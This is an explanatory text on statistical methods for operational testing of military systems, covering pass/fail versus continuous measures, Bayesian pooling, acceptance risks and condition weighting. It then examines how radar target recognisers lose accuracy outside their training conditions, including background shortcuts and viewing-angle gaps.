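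Planners can estimate the saving in drone flights by assuming that the logarithms of the reporting times follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for bare and netted vehicles. If 90% of reports against bare vehicles and 75% against netted ones come within the limit, the average logarithms are about 0.61 standard deviations apart. The planners then need about 34 flights at each level instead of 77. Nine flights in each of eight cells, or 72 in all, would be enough instead of 160.

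*Continuous Metrics for Efficient and Effective Testing* (Freeman and Lillard, 2012) gives a more complete comparison, using a detector for chemical agents. The detector had to detect at least 85% of releases within a minute, and planners wanted to test it under 16 combinations of agent type, concentration, temperature and water vapour. To detect a 10-point change with 90% confidence and 80% power, they would need 224 trials if they recorded only whether the detector responded in time, but 80 if they recorded how long it took.

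Freeman and Lillard also analysed one set of made-up detection times in two ways. Using only pass/fail results, they estimated an 83.5% chance of detection within a minute, with a 90% confidence interval from 60.5% to 94.4%. Using the times themselves, they estimated 91.0%, with an interval from 86.3% to 94.5%. An official could not tell from the first analysis alone whether the detector met its requirement, but the second interval lies entirely above 85%.

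The Operational Test and Evaluation Force warns in its handbook that pass/fail measures can take as much as five to ten times the resources of continuous ones. Gilmore told the navy that testers did not have the resources to rely on pass/fail measures alone, and he expected "great effort" to find a related continuous measure even when the official requirement was a probability.

To test submarine sonar software, the navy played recordings of real encounters to operators and measured how long they took to detect the other submarine. The planned 110 runs covered old and new software, two kinds of target, quiet and loud targets, and two sonar arrays. Lillard and Freeman report that the plan had 89% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation between the software versions, and over 99% power for the other factors.

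The testers departed from the plan. After a first round they chose the most useful remaining runs, and they stopped at 100 because the new software was already clearly faster. Stopping when a result looks convincing raises the risk of a false alarm unless the plan allows for it. The evidence here was still fairly strong, since chance alone would produce such a difference only about once in 400 tests.

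A measurement is useful only if it reflects the mission. Missing a tank by three metres instead of five is no improvement if both shots destroy it. Testers may also need better instruments to record a time or distance than to record a hit. Failures to detect anything are even harder to handle. Testers can record the detection time as longer than the limit, but this works poorly if the recogniser cannot detect some vehicles at all and detects the rest quickly, because a single smooth curve then describes neither group. A requirement such as 99.9% depends on the far end of the curve, where testers have almost no data and the assumed shape largely determines the answer.

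### Using data from earlier tests

The developer has usually run a system many times before its operational test starts, so ignoring those results seems wasteful. DoD's current manual requires planners to assess how much independent testing a program needs and how much data can come from earlier tests. DOT&E's *Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024) also calls for using statistical methods to draw conclusions from simulation and from live data gathered throughout a system's development.

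Analysts usually use Bayesian methods to combine such data. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible they consider each possible success rate before the new test, and update it with the results. The prior can draw on developmental tests, older systems, expert opinion or physical limits, according to *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023).

Analysts face a difficult choice about how much weight to give the earlier data, and they cannot settle it by arithmetic. Suppose the developer's crews reported 38 of 40 netted vehicles in time, and soldiers in the operational test reported 14 of 20, or 70%. If analysts add the two sets together, the success rate is 87%. If they count each developmental flight as a quarter of an operational one, it is 78%.

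DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* advises testers to weight earlier data by their relevance, to state the analysis in advance, and to check how much the answer changes under different assumptions. It permits a shorter or less powerful test when the earlier evidence is good, but it rules out priors so strong that the operational results could hardly change the conclusion.

Pooling can help a great deal when operational data are scarce. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman studied the army's Stryker armoured vehicles, which had to average at least 1,000 miles between mission-ending failures. The usual method divides the miles driven by the number of failures. For the commander's version this gave 8,494 miles, based on one failure among six vehicles, none of which had driven more than 2,000 miles. The estimate from developmental testing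 was less than 2,200 miles. The medical version had no failures, so the usual method could not give an average.

They modeled each version with its own failure rate but assumed the rates were related, since the vehicles share a chassis. They also applied the same downgrade to every version for the move from developmental to operational testing. The results were more believable, with narrower intervals for the versions with few failures. Part of that precision comes from assuming the downgrade is the same for an ambulance as for a mortar carrier.

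The same article shows how a model's assumptions can determine its results. Its second example, which is invented, uses a model in which reliability had to improve after each round of repairs. The model showed improvement in all four vehicles, while separate analyses showed it in only two. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledged that analysts should test how much such results depend on the model. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) later compared several methods on the Stryker data and also stressed that the assumptions need careful justification.

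Developmental test results are often too favourable, and the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) suggests several reasons. The operators are highly trained, they often know what will happen next, there is no enemy, and simulations replace some parts of the system. In one developmental test, contractor technicians ran a turreted vehicle while it stood still on external power, and the turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. In the operational test, where soldiers drove the vehicles under their own power, the turret accounted for 60.4%.

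Analysts can correct for some of this by reweighting the results, for example to match the share of missions over rough ground. Reweighting raised the turret's share from 8% to only 23.9%. It changes how much each observed failure counts, but it cannot add failures that never happened because the vehicle was standing still. The panel supported attempts to combine the two kinds of data but called them "difficult research problems", partly because a system's design often changes between tests.

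Some developmental test results apply to operational use better than others. An earlier National Academies panel noted that a Stryker fitting into a C-130 aircraft during a training exercise is valid evidence that it fits. Effectiveness and survivability usually depend on the situation, so developmental results are a weaker guide to them. The drone's reporting rate measures effectiveness, so the developer's 40 flights should probably get little weight if its crews already knew where the vehicles were.

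Simulated flights need a separate check, because testers can produce thousands of them and they may all contain the same mistake. With few live flights, an ordinary hypothesis test will usually miss a real difference between live and simulated results. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force recommends an equivalence test instead, in which testers have to show that the two differ by less than a chosen margin. At a success rate of 90%, even 80 live flights leave an uncertainty of about 5.5 percentage points in either direction at the usual 5% risk on each side, so they cannot show agreement to within 5 points. More simulated flights would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the live flights.

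## What counts as passing

For American weapons, most of the numbers that define a passing result come from the official requirements. These set a **threshold**, the lowest acceptable value for a measure such as range or detection rate, and often an **objective**, the higher value the users would like. Both go into the program's baseline, along with limits on cost and schedule. DoD also requires test planners to list the measures and criteria that a system must meet before each decision to proceed with it.

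Even when a system meets every threshold, testers still have to resolve its **critical operational issues**, which are questions about the mission. For the drone, one might be "Can the platoon find and report enemy vehicles before they move?"

### System performance and mission success

By January 2010 Gilmore had noticed that the test agencies were judging effectiveness in different ways. He suspected that DoD's instruction was confusing them by giving operational testing several purposes. His memorandum, DOT&E's *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010), separates two kinds of measure. A **measure of performance** describes the equipment, such as the share of vehicles that the recogniser labels correctly. A **measure of effectiveness** describes what the unit achieves with the equipment, such as the share of vehicles that the platoon reports in time. Program managers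 often have to meet performance requirements, and acquisition officials need to know whether they did. But Gilmore ruled that testers could not judge effectiveness on measures of performance alone.

Gilmore pointed out that judging a system by whether it meets its accuracy threshold can lead to mistakes in both directions. A recogniser might meet the threshold but raise so many false alarms that operators stop looking at it. Another might miss the threshold by three points and still help platoons find twice as many vehicles as before. Gilmore also wanted testers to include the other systems that the mission depends on, because a drone doesn't help if the platoon's radio cannot send the report.

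The final verdict is a judgement about the mission and can't be calculated from the thresholds met and missed. Gilmore promised that his reports would continue to state definitely whether each system was effective and suitable, and he required the agencies to judge on the same basis. An evaluator can also reach an intermediate verdict, such as "partially effective", when a unit can do some of its missions with the system but not others. That verdict is useful only if the report specifies which missions and conditions it covers.

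### Comparison with the old system

Testers can also ask whether a new system is better than the one it replaces, as the army did with the Longbow Apache. The comparison helps when testers cannot control the conditions, because a hazy week affects both systems. It works best when both systems face the same tests in every condition, which DOT&E calls a matched design.

The crews are harder to match. Soldiers may have used the old system for years and the new one for a month, and the 1998 National Research Council panel noted that it is unclear what equal training would then mean. The panel suggested using results from a preliminary test to divide the more able users evenly between the systems, and having each system go first equally often.

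A comparison takes more work, since testers have to run the old system too, and beating a poor system does not make the new one good enough. But it can show that a system that misses its threshold is still better than the old one. If platoons with binoculars report 40% of vehicles in snow, a drone that raises this to 60% may be worth having even if its threshold is 90%.

### The risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one

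With a limited number of trials, any pass rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. The government may accept a bad system (the **government's risk**), or it may reject a good one (the **manufacturer's risk**). An **operating characteristic curve** shows both risks by plotting the chance of passing against the system's true success rate, which nobody knows in a real test. Suppose the drone has to show a 90% success rate. These are points on the curves for two possible rules:

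| True success rate | Chance of passing: 22 flights, no failures | Chance of passing: 65 flights, up to 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 64% | 96% |
| 95% | 32% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 85% | 3% | 1% |

The government's risk at a true success rate of 90% is the same under both rules. But the short test rejects more than a third of drones that succeed 98% of the time, while the long test rejects only 4%. For a fixed number of flights, allowing more failures reduces the manufacturer's risk but increases the government's, so reducing both requires more flights.

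Statisticians usually choose a rule by fixing two points on the curve: a good success rate that should nearly always pass and a bad one that should nearly always fail. The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) shows what can happen when officials fix only one. (The helmet test is a live-fire test, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The army used to fire 20 shots at its helmets and allow no penetrations. The testing office replaced this with a test that fired 240 shots at 48 helmets and allowed 17 penetrations. The new test covered four helmet sizes instead of one and gave much more precise estimates. The office chose the limit of 17 so that helmets with a 10% chance of penetration per shot would pass at most 10% of the time. The review committee found no scientific basis for that standard, and actual helmets had a penetration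 rate of about 0.5% or less. If the rate rose tenfold to 5%, the helmets would pass the old test a little more than a third of the time and the new one about 95% of the time.

The larger test therefore gave manufacturers less reason to maintain quality. Gilmore had acknowledged in a letter to Representative Louise Slaughter that the larger test would make passing easier for helmets better than the standard. The committee showed that a test with 77 shots and one allowed penetration would do better, because helmets as good as the current ones would pass at least 90% of the time and helmets ten times worse would pass at most 10% of the time.

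The committee also wanted testers to report more than whether a test was passed. One penetration in 240 shots and ten in 240 both pass, but at 90% confidence, the true penetration rate could be as high as 1.6% in the first case and about 6% in the second.

### One recogniser, two verdicts

Suppose that testers have established, with negligible error, that a recogniser identifies 98% of vehicles in clear conditions and 60% in snow. The threshold is 90%. If *s* is the share of missions flown over snow, the average success rate in percent is:

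98 × (1 − *s*) + 60 × *s* = 98 − 38*s*

The recogniser passes with 10% snow, where the average is 94.2%, but fails with 70% snow, where the average is 71.4%. The result changes from pass to fail at about 21% snow.

A requirement for "90% accuracy" is therefore incomplete until somebody states the mix of conditions. DoD does this in the operational mode summary and mission profile, which gives the expected relative frequency of each way of using a system. The 1998 panel added that testers could weight an average by military importance as well as frequency. The choice of weights can also decide whether a system passes. Suppose 10% of missions are over snow. If each snow mission counts double, the average is 91.1% and the recogniser passes, but if each counts triple, the average is 88.5% and it fails.

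There are three obvious ways to apply the threshold:

| Criterion | 10% snow | 70% snow |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: the weighted average must reach 90% | Pass | Fail |
| Per-condition: a separate verdict for each condition | Pass in clear, fail in snow | Pass in clear, fail in snow |
| Worst-condition: the whole system fails if any condition is below 90% | Fail | Fail |

The pooled criterion needs the fewest trials and, if the weights are right, predicts how many missions will succeed overall. But it lets good results in clear weather make up for bad ones in snow, which can distort the developer's priorities. With 25% snow, the recogniser averages 88.5%, just short of the 90% needed to pass. The developer can close the gap by raising accuracy in snow from 60% to 66%, or by raising accuracy in clear conditions from 98% to 100% without fixing the snow problem. The helmet committee found that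 modest differences between sizes, shot locations and environments hardly change the helmets' chance of passing a pooled test. The risks are therefore easy to calculate, but a pooled result reveals little about such differences.

Under the per-condition criterion, the verdicts stay the same when the weather forecast changes. An authority could approve the recogniser for clear conditions only, or set a lower threshold for snow if, say, 75% would still be useful there. However, this criterion requires more trials, because showing a 90% success rate with 90% confidence takes 22 successful flights in each condition instead of 22 overall.

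Requiring a pass in every condition also makes good systems more likely to fail. A drone that succeeds on 98% of flights in every condition has a 64% chance of passing the 22-flight test in one condition, but less than a 3% chance of passing it in all eight cells of the half fraction. With the 65-flight rule, its chance of passing in all eight is 71%, but testing them takes 520 flights.

The worst-condition criterion makes sense when a failure anywhere would be intolerable, or when an enemy can choose the conditions. An enemy who learns that the recogniser fails in snow will move vehicles when it snows, so the expected 10% share of missions in snow will no longer be a good guide. Otherwise, testers who use the criterion can reject a useful system because it fails in a condition it rarely meets. The result also depends on how finely testers divide the conditions, since splitting "snow" into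 fresh snow, old snow and snow on netting will usually reveal a condition in which the system does worse than it does in snow overall.

A worst-condition rule can fail a good system by chance. Suppose a recogniser succeeds 95% of the time in every condition, and testers fly it 20 times in each of eight conditions. There is a 47% chance that at least one condition will show a success rate below 90%. A fair rule has to allow for this, which again takes more trials.

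### Attaching probabilities to the conditions

The snow example shows how much depends on the mix of conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to make that mix explicit before testing starts. In a similar example from the paper, an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test set that is nine-tenths cats and 86% on one that is nine-tenths dogs. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it scores 90.7%.

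The method starts with a structured list of what the system can encounter and the properties each thing can have. For an automatic train, this includes weather, types of track, signals and road crossings. Each combination of properties defines a class of situations, and each class needs a probability. There are too many classes to assign probabilities by hand, so the tester specifies only how common each property is and, roughly, how some properties depend on others. High-speed lines, for example, tend to have long sections and gentle curves. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Testers draw test cases at random from this model, so the more likely a situation is, the more often it is tested.

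The model also gives the tester a rule for when to stop. Let *p₀* be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate that the developer expects, which Wiesbrock suggests setting at about half of *p₀*. The number of test cases is then at least:

*n* = (*z₁*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z₂*√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)))² / (*p₀* − *p*)²

Here *z₁* depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good system and *z₂* on the risk of accepting a bad one. If both risks are 10%, both values are 1.28. For a 90% threshold, *p₀* is 10% and *p* is 5%, and the tester needs 177 cases. A 99.9% threshold requires about 19,000 cases. Wiesbrock also discusses a requirement that a train fail to detect a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases, for which the formula gives about 1.9 billion test cases. Wiesbrock recommends using the method together with simulation, but the simulated cases then need checking against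 live ones.

If snow makes up 10% of the conditions in the model, only about 18 of the 177 cases will be in snow, so the basic method is a pooled test with well-documented weights. Wiesbrock recognises that such a test can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose the train's detector misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the requirement even though the detector fails one group 200 times as often as the other. The remedy is to run the calculation separately for each group, which brings back the large number of cases that per-condition testing requires.

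Testers can also use the probabilities to reweight results they already have, including those from a balanced design, but the resulting estimate is less precise. Suppose 20 of 100 flights with the recogniser were in snow, and the army then expects 70% snow. The standard error of the reweighted average is about 7.7 percentage points. It would have been 4.2 points if 70 of the flights had been in snow.

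The method's weak point is its probabilities. Several of those in the railway example are uniform, meaning that every option is equally likely. The method also works best if the failure rate is the same throughout each class, and Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly arrange this systematically. A research project used a rudimentary version to produce test cases for a railway object detector, but the method has yet to be thoroughly tried on an AI system or compared with conventional methods. For now, it is probably most useful because it requires the customer, developer and tester to agree in writing on the expected conditions.

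### Fixed thresholds or characterisation

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that people cannot easily bend it after seeing the results. The manufacturer, the program manager and the command waiting for the drone may all want it to pass. The 1998 panel thought these differing incentives made objective rules especially important. It wanted everyone to agree in advance on what counts as a chance to fire, a successful attack or an invalid trial, and on how to treat data from a run cut short by an accident. Otherwise someone could decide after a failed flight that the wind had been too strong for it to count.

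A threshold also makes officials accountable, because Congress can ask them why they fielded a system that missed it. And a threshold can put the burden of proof on those who say the system works. Gilmore wrote in 2013 that when a requirement truly must be met, testers should assume the system is failing unless its results are statistically significantly above the threshold.

But a firm rule works well only if its number is well chosen, as the helmet test showed. The case for characterisation is that "98% in clear conditions and 60% in snow" is more useful than "pass" or "fail". With those figures, a commander can keep the drone for clear days, the developer knows what to fix, and anyone can recalculate the average when the army moves somewhere colder. Gilmore also argued that if a test is precise enough to characterise performance across the conditions, it can show about as precisely whether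 the system meets its requirement in them.

Characterisation leaves more room for argument, though. An official who wants the drone can emphasise the 98% and treat the 60% as a detail. To prevent this, the army could set the weights and a minimum for each important condition before the test, and still publish the separate results.

The army did something similar with its helmets in 2012. In its revised test, the first 22 shots must produce no penetrations. If a design passes, testers fire another 218 shots, with up to 17 penetrations allowed. Helmets with a 5% penetration rate would fail the first stage about two times in three, so manufacturers have good reason to keep the rate low. For helmets that pass the first stage, the full 240 shots still show how results differ between sizes and environments. The National Research Council committee noted that this essentially separates the decision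 to buy the helmets from the work of characterising their performance.

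## Target recognition outside its training conditions

When conditions change, a real target recogniser can lose at least as much accuracy as the hypothetical one that identifies 98% of vehicles in clear conditions and 60% in snow. The best public evidence concerns radar. In the 1990s, a US research program recorded radar images of military vehicles from many angles and released a large set of them. Researchers have tested recognisers on those images ever since.

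### How radar images a vehicle

Most of this research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends radio pulses towards the ground from a series of points along its path, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The method works at night and through cloud. A tank appears in the image as a cluster of bright spots, where corners and flat plates reflected the pulses straight back, with a dark shadow behind it. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives two main reasons why one vehicle can produce very different images. First, the image is a flat projection of a solid object, so the vehicle's shape in the image changes when the vehicle turns or the radar's view gets steeper. Second, echoes from surfaces that fall in the same small patch of the image interfere with each other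 and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. Moving the radar by a few degrees hardly changes the vehicle's outline but can rearrange the speckle.

Crews add to the variation when they turn a turret, open a hatch, strap on fuel drums or park beside a building. Recognisers of the time often compared each new image with stored templates, and Dudgeon called measuring and storing all these variations in combination "an onerous task indeed". Template matching could work well if the developers knew what the vehicle looked like and the ground around it was uniform, but it worked less well on varied vehicles among buildings and other machinery.

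### MSTAR and its extended operating conditions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force set up the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR) to deal with this variation. Its recogniser did not depend only on stored images. It started with a guess about which vehicle it was looking at and how the vehicle stood, used a model to predict the radar image, and compared the prediction with the real one. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explain that such a system can handle new situations without retraining, because it can adjust the model. To find out how well this worked, the program tested it under **extended operating conditions** that were meant to reflect real battlefields:

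- viewing angle, including every direction around the vehicle, a range of depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and a range of squint angles (how far forward or back it looks from straight sideways);
- vehicle variants, since two tanks of the same type can differ in build and attached equipment;
- moved parts, such as a turned turret;
- concealment, either by an object in front of the vehicle or by layover, in which echoes from the top of something tall appear in the wrong place and cover the vehicle in the image.

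Researchers now use the term "extended condition" more broadly. *A Compact Methodology to Understand, Evaluate, and Predict the Performance* (2014), a review of methods for evaluating recognisers, describes an extended condition as one "away" from the training conditions. If only the viewing angle changes, testers can measure that distance in degrees. It is much less clear whether a camouflage net is further away than a turned turret. The review found few attempts to put conditions on a common scale.

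The standard test on the public MSTAR images stays very close to the training conditions. Developers train a recogniser on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types at a depression angle of 17° and test it on 3,203 images at 15°. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, note that both sets contain the same vehicles with the same equipment in the same places. Neural networks now score about 99% on this test. A similar test for the army's drone would be to fly it over the same trucks on the same dry range in June and again in July.

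Larger changes of angle make recognition harder. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of MSTAR research, reports that methods trained at 17° averaged 98.15% accuracy when tested at 30° and 76.32% when tested at 45°. The average error rate was therefore almost 13 times as high at 45°. Even 76% may overstate how well the methods work, because the usual version of this test has only three vehicle types (a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun), so guessing would be right a third of the time. The 878 test images at 45° also show just one vehicle of each type, so they provide little evidence about other vehicles of those types.

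Camus and colleagues tested how well a network trained on one vehicle recognises others of the same type. The public images include three T-72 tanks and three BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, which differ in details such as side skirts. They trained a network on all ten vehicle types, using only one T-72 and one BMP-2, and repeated the training 100 times to average out chance variation. The network recognised the T-72 it had trained on in 93% of test images, but the other two in only 72%. For the BMP-2s, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%.

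The loss varied widely between vehicles. Of two networks trained on different T-72s, one recognised a third T-72 in 84% of images and the other in only 65%. One BMP-2 was slightly easier to recognise than the BMP-2 in the training data. The experiment used only three vehicles of each of two types, too few to estimate the usual loss reliably, but it shows that a test on the training vehicles can greatly overstate how well a network recognises other vehicles of the same type.

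There is less public evidence on concealment. *Investigation of the influence of camouflage on the ATR performance* (2005), a paper for a NATO meeting, found that camouflage markedly affected recognition in detailed radar images, and that the effect depended on how much of the area around the target was covered. A decoy built to fool cameras and heat sensors did not fool the radar recogniser. Testers therefore cannot assume that a trick that works on one sensor will work on another.

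In service, several of these conditions will often occur together. In *An Evaluation of SAR ATR Algorithm Performance Sensitivity to MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions* (1998), John Mossing and Timothy Ross, two of the program's evaluators, tested conditions one at a time and then in particular combinations. They used a simple recogniser that picked the template with the smallest average squared difference from the image. It could score almost perfectly near its training conditions, but its performance was sensitive to departures from them. Mossing and Ross cautioned that even the combinations did not reproduce the conditions of a real battlefield.

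Three years later, Higdon (2001) reported in an Air Force master's thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, that evaluators still usually changed one condition at a time. They therefore could not see the combined effect of, for example, camouflage and a revetment (a protective bank of earth around a vehicle). Higdon recommended the factorial designs that testers later adopted for other weapons, and showed with simulated results that they gave better estimates. Because Higdon chose the size of the combined effects, the simulation supports the test method but does not measure how strongly camouflage and revetments interact for a real recogniser.

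### Accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility

MSTAR's evaluators had to report to program managers, users and developers, who wanted to know different things. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed four concepts of performance: **accuracy**, **extensibility**, **robustness** and **utility**. They wanted evaluators to think explicitly about how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions that the recogniser's models cover. The 2014 review adds a further set, the conditions in which people will operate the system. The four concepts can be matched to these sets roughly as follows:

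| Concept | Performance in | Example, for a recogniser trained on bare T-72s at 17° |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Conditions found in the training data | A new image of a bare T-72 at 17° |
| Extensibility | Conditions missing from the training data but covered by the recogniser's models | A T-72 with its turret turned, if the model has a moving turret |
| Robustness | Conditions that neither the training data nor the models cover | A T-72 under a kind of net that nobody modelled |
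| Utility | The conditions of actual use | All the vehicles a unit meets, in the mix in which it meets them |

The standard MSTAR test measures little besides accuracy. To estimate utility, which is what buyers mostly care about, testers need results from outside the training conditions and a forecast of how common each condition will be.

The distinction between extensibility and robustness made sense for MSTAR's own recogniser because its developers could list what its models covered. A neural network trained only on recorded images has no such list. Nobody can check from a specification whether it has learned what a T-72 looks like with the turret turned, so in practice every new condition is a test of robustness.

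Zelnio, Garber and colleagues, who belong to the same research community, argued that target recognition had been solved only for problems in which the training conditions fully represent the test conditions. For those problems, accuracy is the only measure needed.

The program's evaluations were independent of its developers. Ross and Mossing (1999) wrote in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that three years of these evaluations had given the program a more mature understanding of what independence requires. Researchers later proposed standard data packages for the whole field. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* recommends that each package state which operating conditions it covers and include a portion withheld for government assessments.

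### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

Even a high score under the training conditions can be misleading, because a network may achieve it without recognising the vehicle. In MSTAR, each vehicle stands in the same place in the training and test images, so a network can identify the vehicle's type from the ground around it.

Researchers have known for more than 20 years that recognition methods can score well by exploiting the background that training and test images share. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed this for several methods and warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions.

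Later researchers studied the problem in two ways. Belloni and colleagues hid parts of the test images from a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing trained and tested on images of the vehicle alone and reported 97.2% accuracy. These results are compatible. The first method tests what a trained network depends on, although the blank area may itself cause errors, and the second tests how much information one part of the image contains. In MSTAR, the vehicle contains nearly all the information a network needs, but a network trained on whole images will also use the background.

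By 2025, many methods scored close to the maximum on MSTAR, so it was a poor way to compare them. That year, a laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of radar images, according to *SAR-GTR* (2025). It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, including a factory and woodland. This variety might have been expected to remove the background problem.

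Shaya tested this with ConvNeXt-Small, a neural network that had first learned from ordinary photographs. Each experiment used one of four inputs, the same in training and testing:

- the full image;
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle blanked out;
- the vehicle only, with everything outside a square blanked out;
- the mask position only, a plain outline of where the blanked square was, with no radar image at all.

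The square was the same size for every vehicle within an experiment, so the network could not use its size to tell a bus from a car. The mask-position input tests whether the vehicle's position in the image reveals its type. All results are averages over three training runs.

| Input | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
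| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The background-only images from MSTAR contained only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge, but the network still identified the vehicle type in almost three-quarters of them. On the newer dataset, it identified the vehicle type in 63.3% of images with the vehicle removed, about 25 times the rate expected from random guessing. The position of the mask explains very little of this accuracy.

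One likely reason is how the dataset's makers divided the images. The standard ATRNet-STAR test randomly assigns 70% of them to training and 30% to testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random division will often put one in the training set and another in the test set. Collecting images in several scenes does not help much if every scene appears in both sets.

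The "new scenes" test avoids this by training the network on sandstone and bare soil, then testing it in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy on the full images was 96.8% in the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with some gain in all three, so the background that had helped the network in the training scenes was causing errors in the new ones.

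Those 8 points are a small part of the fall, however. Even with the background removed, accuracy dropped from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. The surroundings may still explain some of that drop, because the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide, which left a good deal of nearby ground in view. The experiment does not separate this effect from other possible causes.

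The background-only result has a similar weakness. At shallow angles a tall vehicle can cast a long shadow, and part of it may have extended beyond the blanked square. Heiligers and Huizing reported 77% accuracy on MSTAR from the shadow alone. But if shadows explained most of the 63.3%, the network should also have been able to use them in new scenes, where its background-only accuracy was only 6.9%. Most of the background information was probably specific to the places where the researchers had collected the images.

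Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only results next to every accuracy figure, along with the size of the mask. This takes two extra training runs for each test, which is little work compared with collecting new radar images. These controls would have shown that a score of 90.8% was weak evidence that a recogniser could identify a vehicle elsewhere, although they would not have measured its performance in woodland.

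### Distance from the nearest training angle

Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR to study viewing angle more systematically than the older MSTAR tests allow. The dataset has images at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Each training set had 230 images of each vehicle type, divided equally among its angles, so adding angles did not add data.

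| Gap to nearest training angle | Number of training angles | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1 | 57.9% | 41.6–71.9% |
| 15° | 2 | 57.5% | 38.6–72.5% |
| 15° | 3 | 56.3% | 36.7–68.1% |
| 30° | 1 | 39.3% | 30.0–47.4% |
| 30° | 2 | 36.8% | 29.7–43.8% |
| 45° | 1 | 26.0% | 22.4–29.7% |

For networks trained at one angle, accuracy fell by 13 to 19 percentage points with each extra 15° between the training and test angles. Adding more training angles at the same distance made almost no difference, even when they lay on both sides of the test angle. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Adding a more distant angle could reduce accuracy. A network trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9% at 45°, because half its training images came from the less useful angle.

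A buyer learns little from a developer's claim that a recogniser was trained at three angles. The buyer needs to know how far the angles in actual use are from the nearest training angle. Even that gap is only a rough guide to accuracy, which ranged from 37% to 73% at a gap of 15°. Recognisers trained at other angles did worst at the steepest angle, 60°, where the best score was 41.6%. Even within the range of the training angles, interpolation may be unsafe if the gaps between them are wide.

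These results depend on the fixed number of images. A developer who adds an angle will usually add images too, and Shaya did not test whether that would help. The figures also don't give a general rule for points lost per degree. The older methods averaged 98% on MSTAR at a gap of 13°, but they chose among only three vehicle types, while Shaya's networks chose among 40.

A recogniser's training images or library may also be complete for some vehicles and not for others. An air force is likely to have many more radar images of its own trucks than of an enemy's newest launcher. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one, then tested them on all 40 types at the angle missing for those ten. Shaya rotated the types so that each had its images at that angle left out once.

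At a 45° gap, the networks identified only 9.0% of the images of missing types, compared with 22.4% when all 40 types were missing at that angle. Having good data on other vehicles thus made the results for the missing ones worse. The networks assigned 89.5% of these images to one of the 30 types in the library, whereas guessing would have assigned 75%. Apparently they had learned to associate steep-angle images with the vehicles they had seen from a steep angle. The effect was smaller at a 30° gap, where accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and slight at 15°.

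An operator could easily miss this problem, because the networks identified 69% of the images of library types at the same steep angle. When shown a missing type, they usually named some other vehicle and did not mark the answer as a guess. Shaya suggests using the viewing angle, which the radar operator always knows, to decide when to refer an image to a human analyst. For each vehicle that might be in the image, the system would check how far the angle is from the nearest training image of that vehicle, and refer the image if the gap is large. Checking only the vehicle the recogniser named would usually have missed the errors in the experiment, because that vehicle typically had training images at exactly that angle. If many types lack training images near some angle, the system will have to refer nearly every image taken there to the analyst.

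### Reports from the field

Much less information is public about recognisers that armed forces have tried out themselves. In December 2021, Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, had described an experimental targeting program. The program first received data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its answers. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

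The story fits the laboratory results well, especially Shaya's networks that named the wrong vehicle. But it is weak evidence, because it is one official's spoken recollection, with an approximate figure and no count of the images behind it. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so even if the 25% is exact, nobody can tell from the story which change caused the poor performance.

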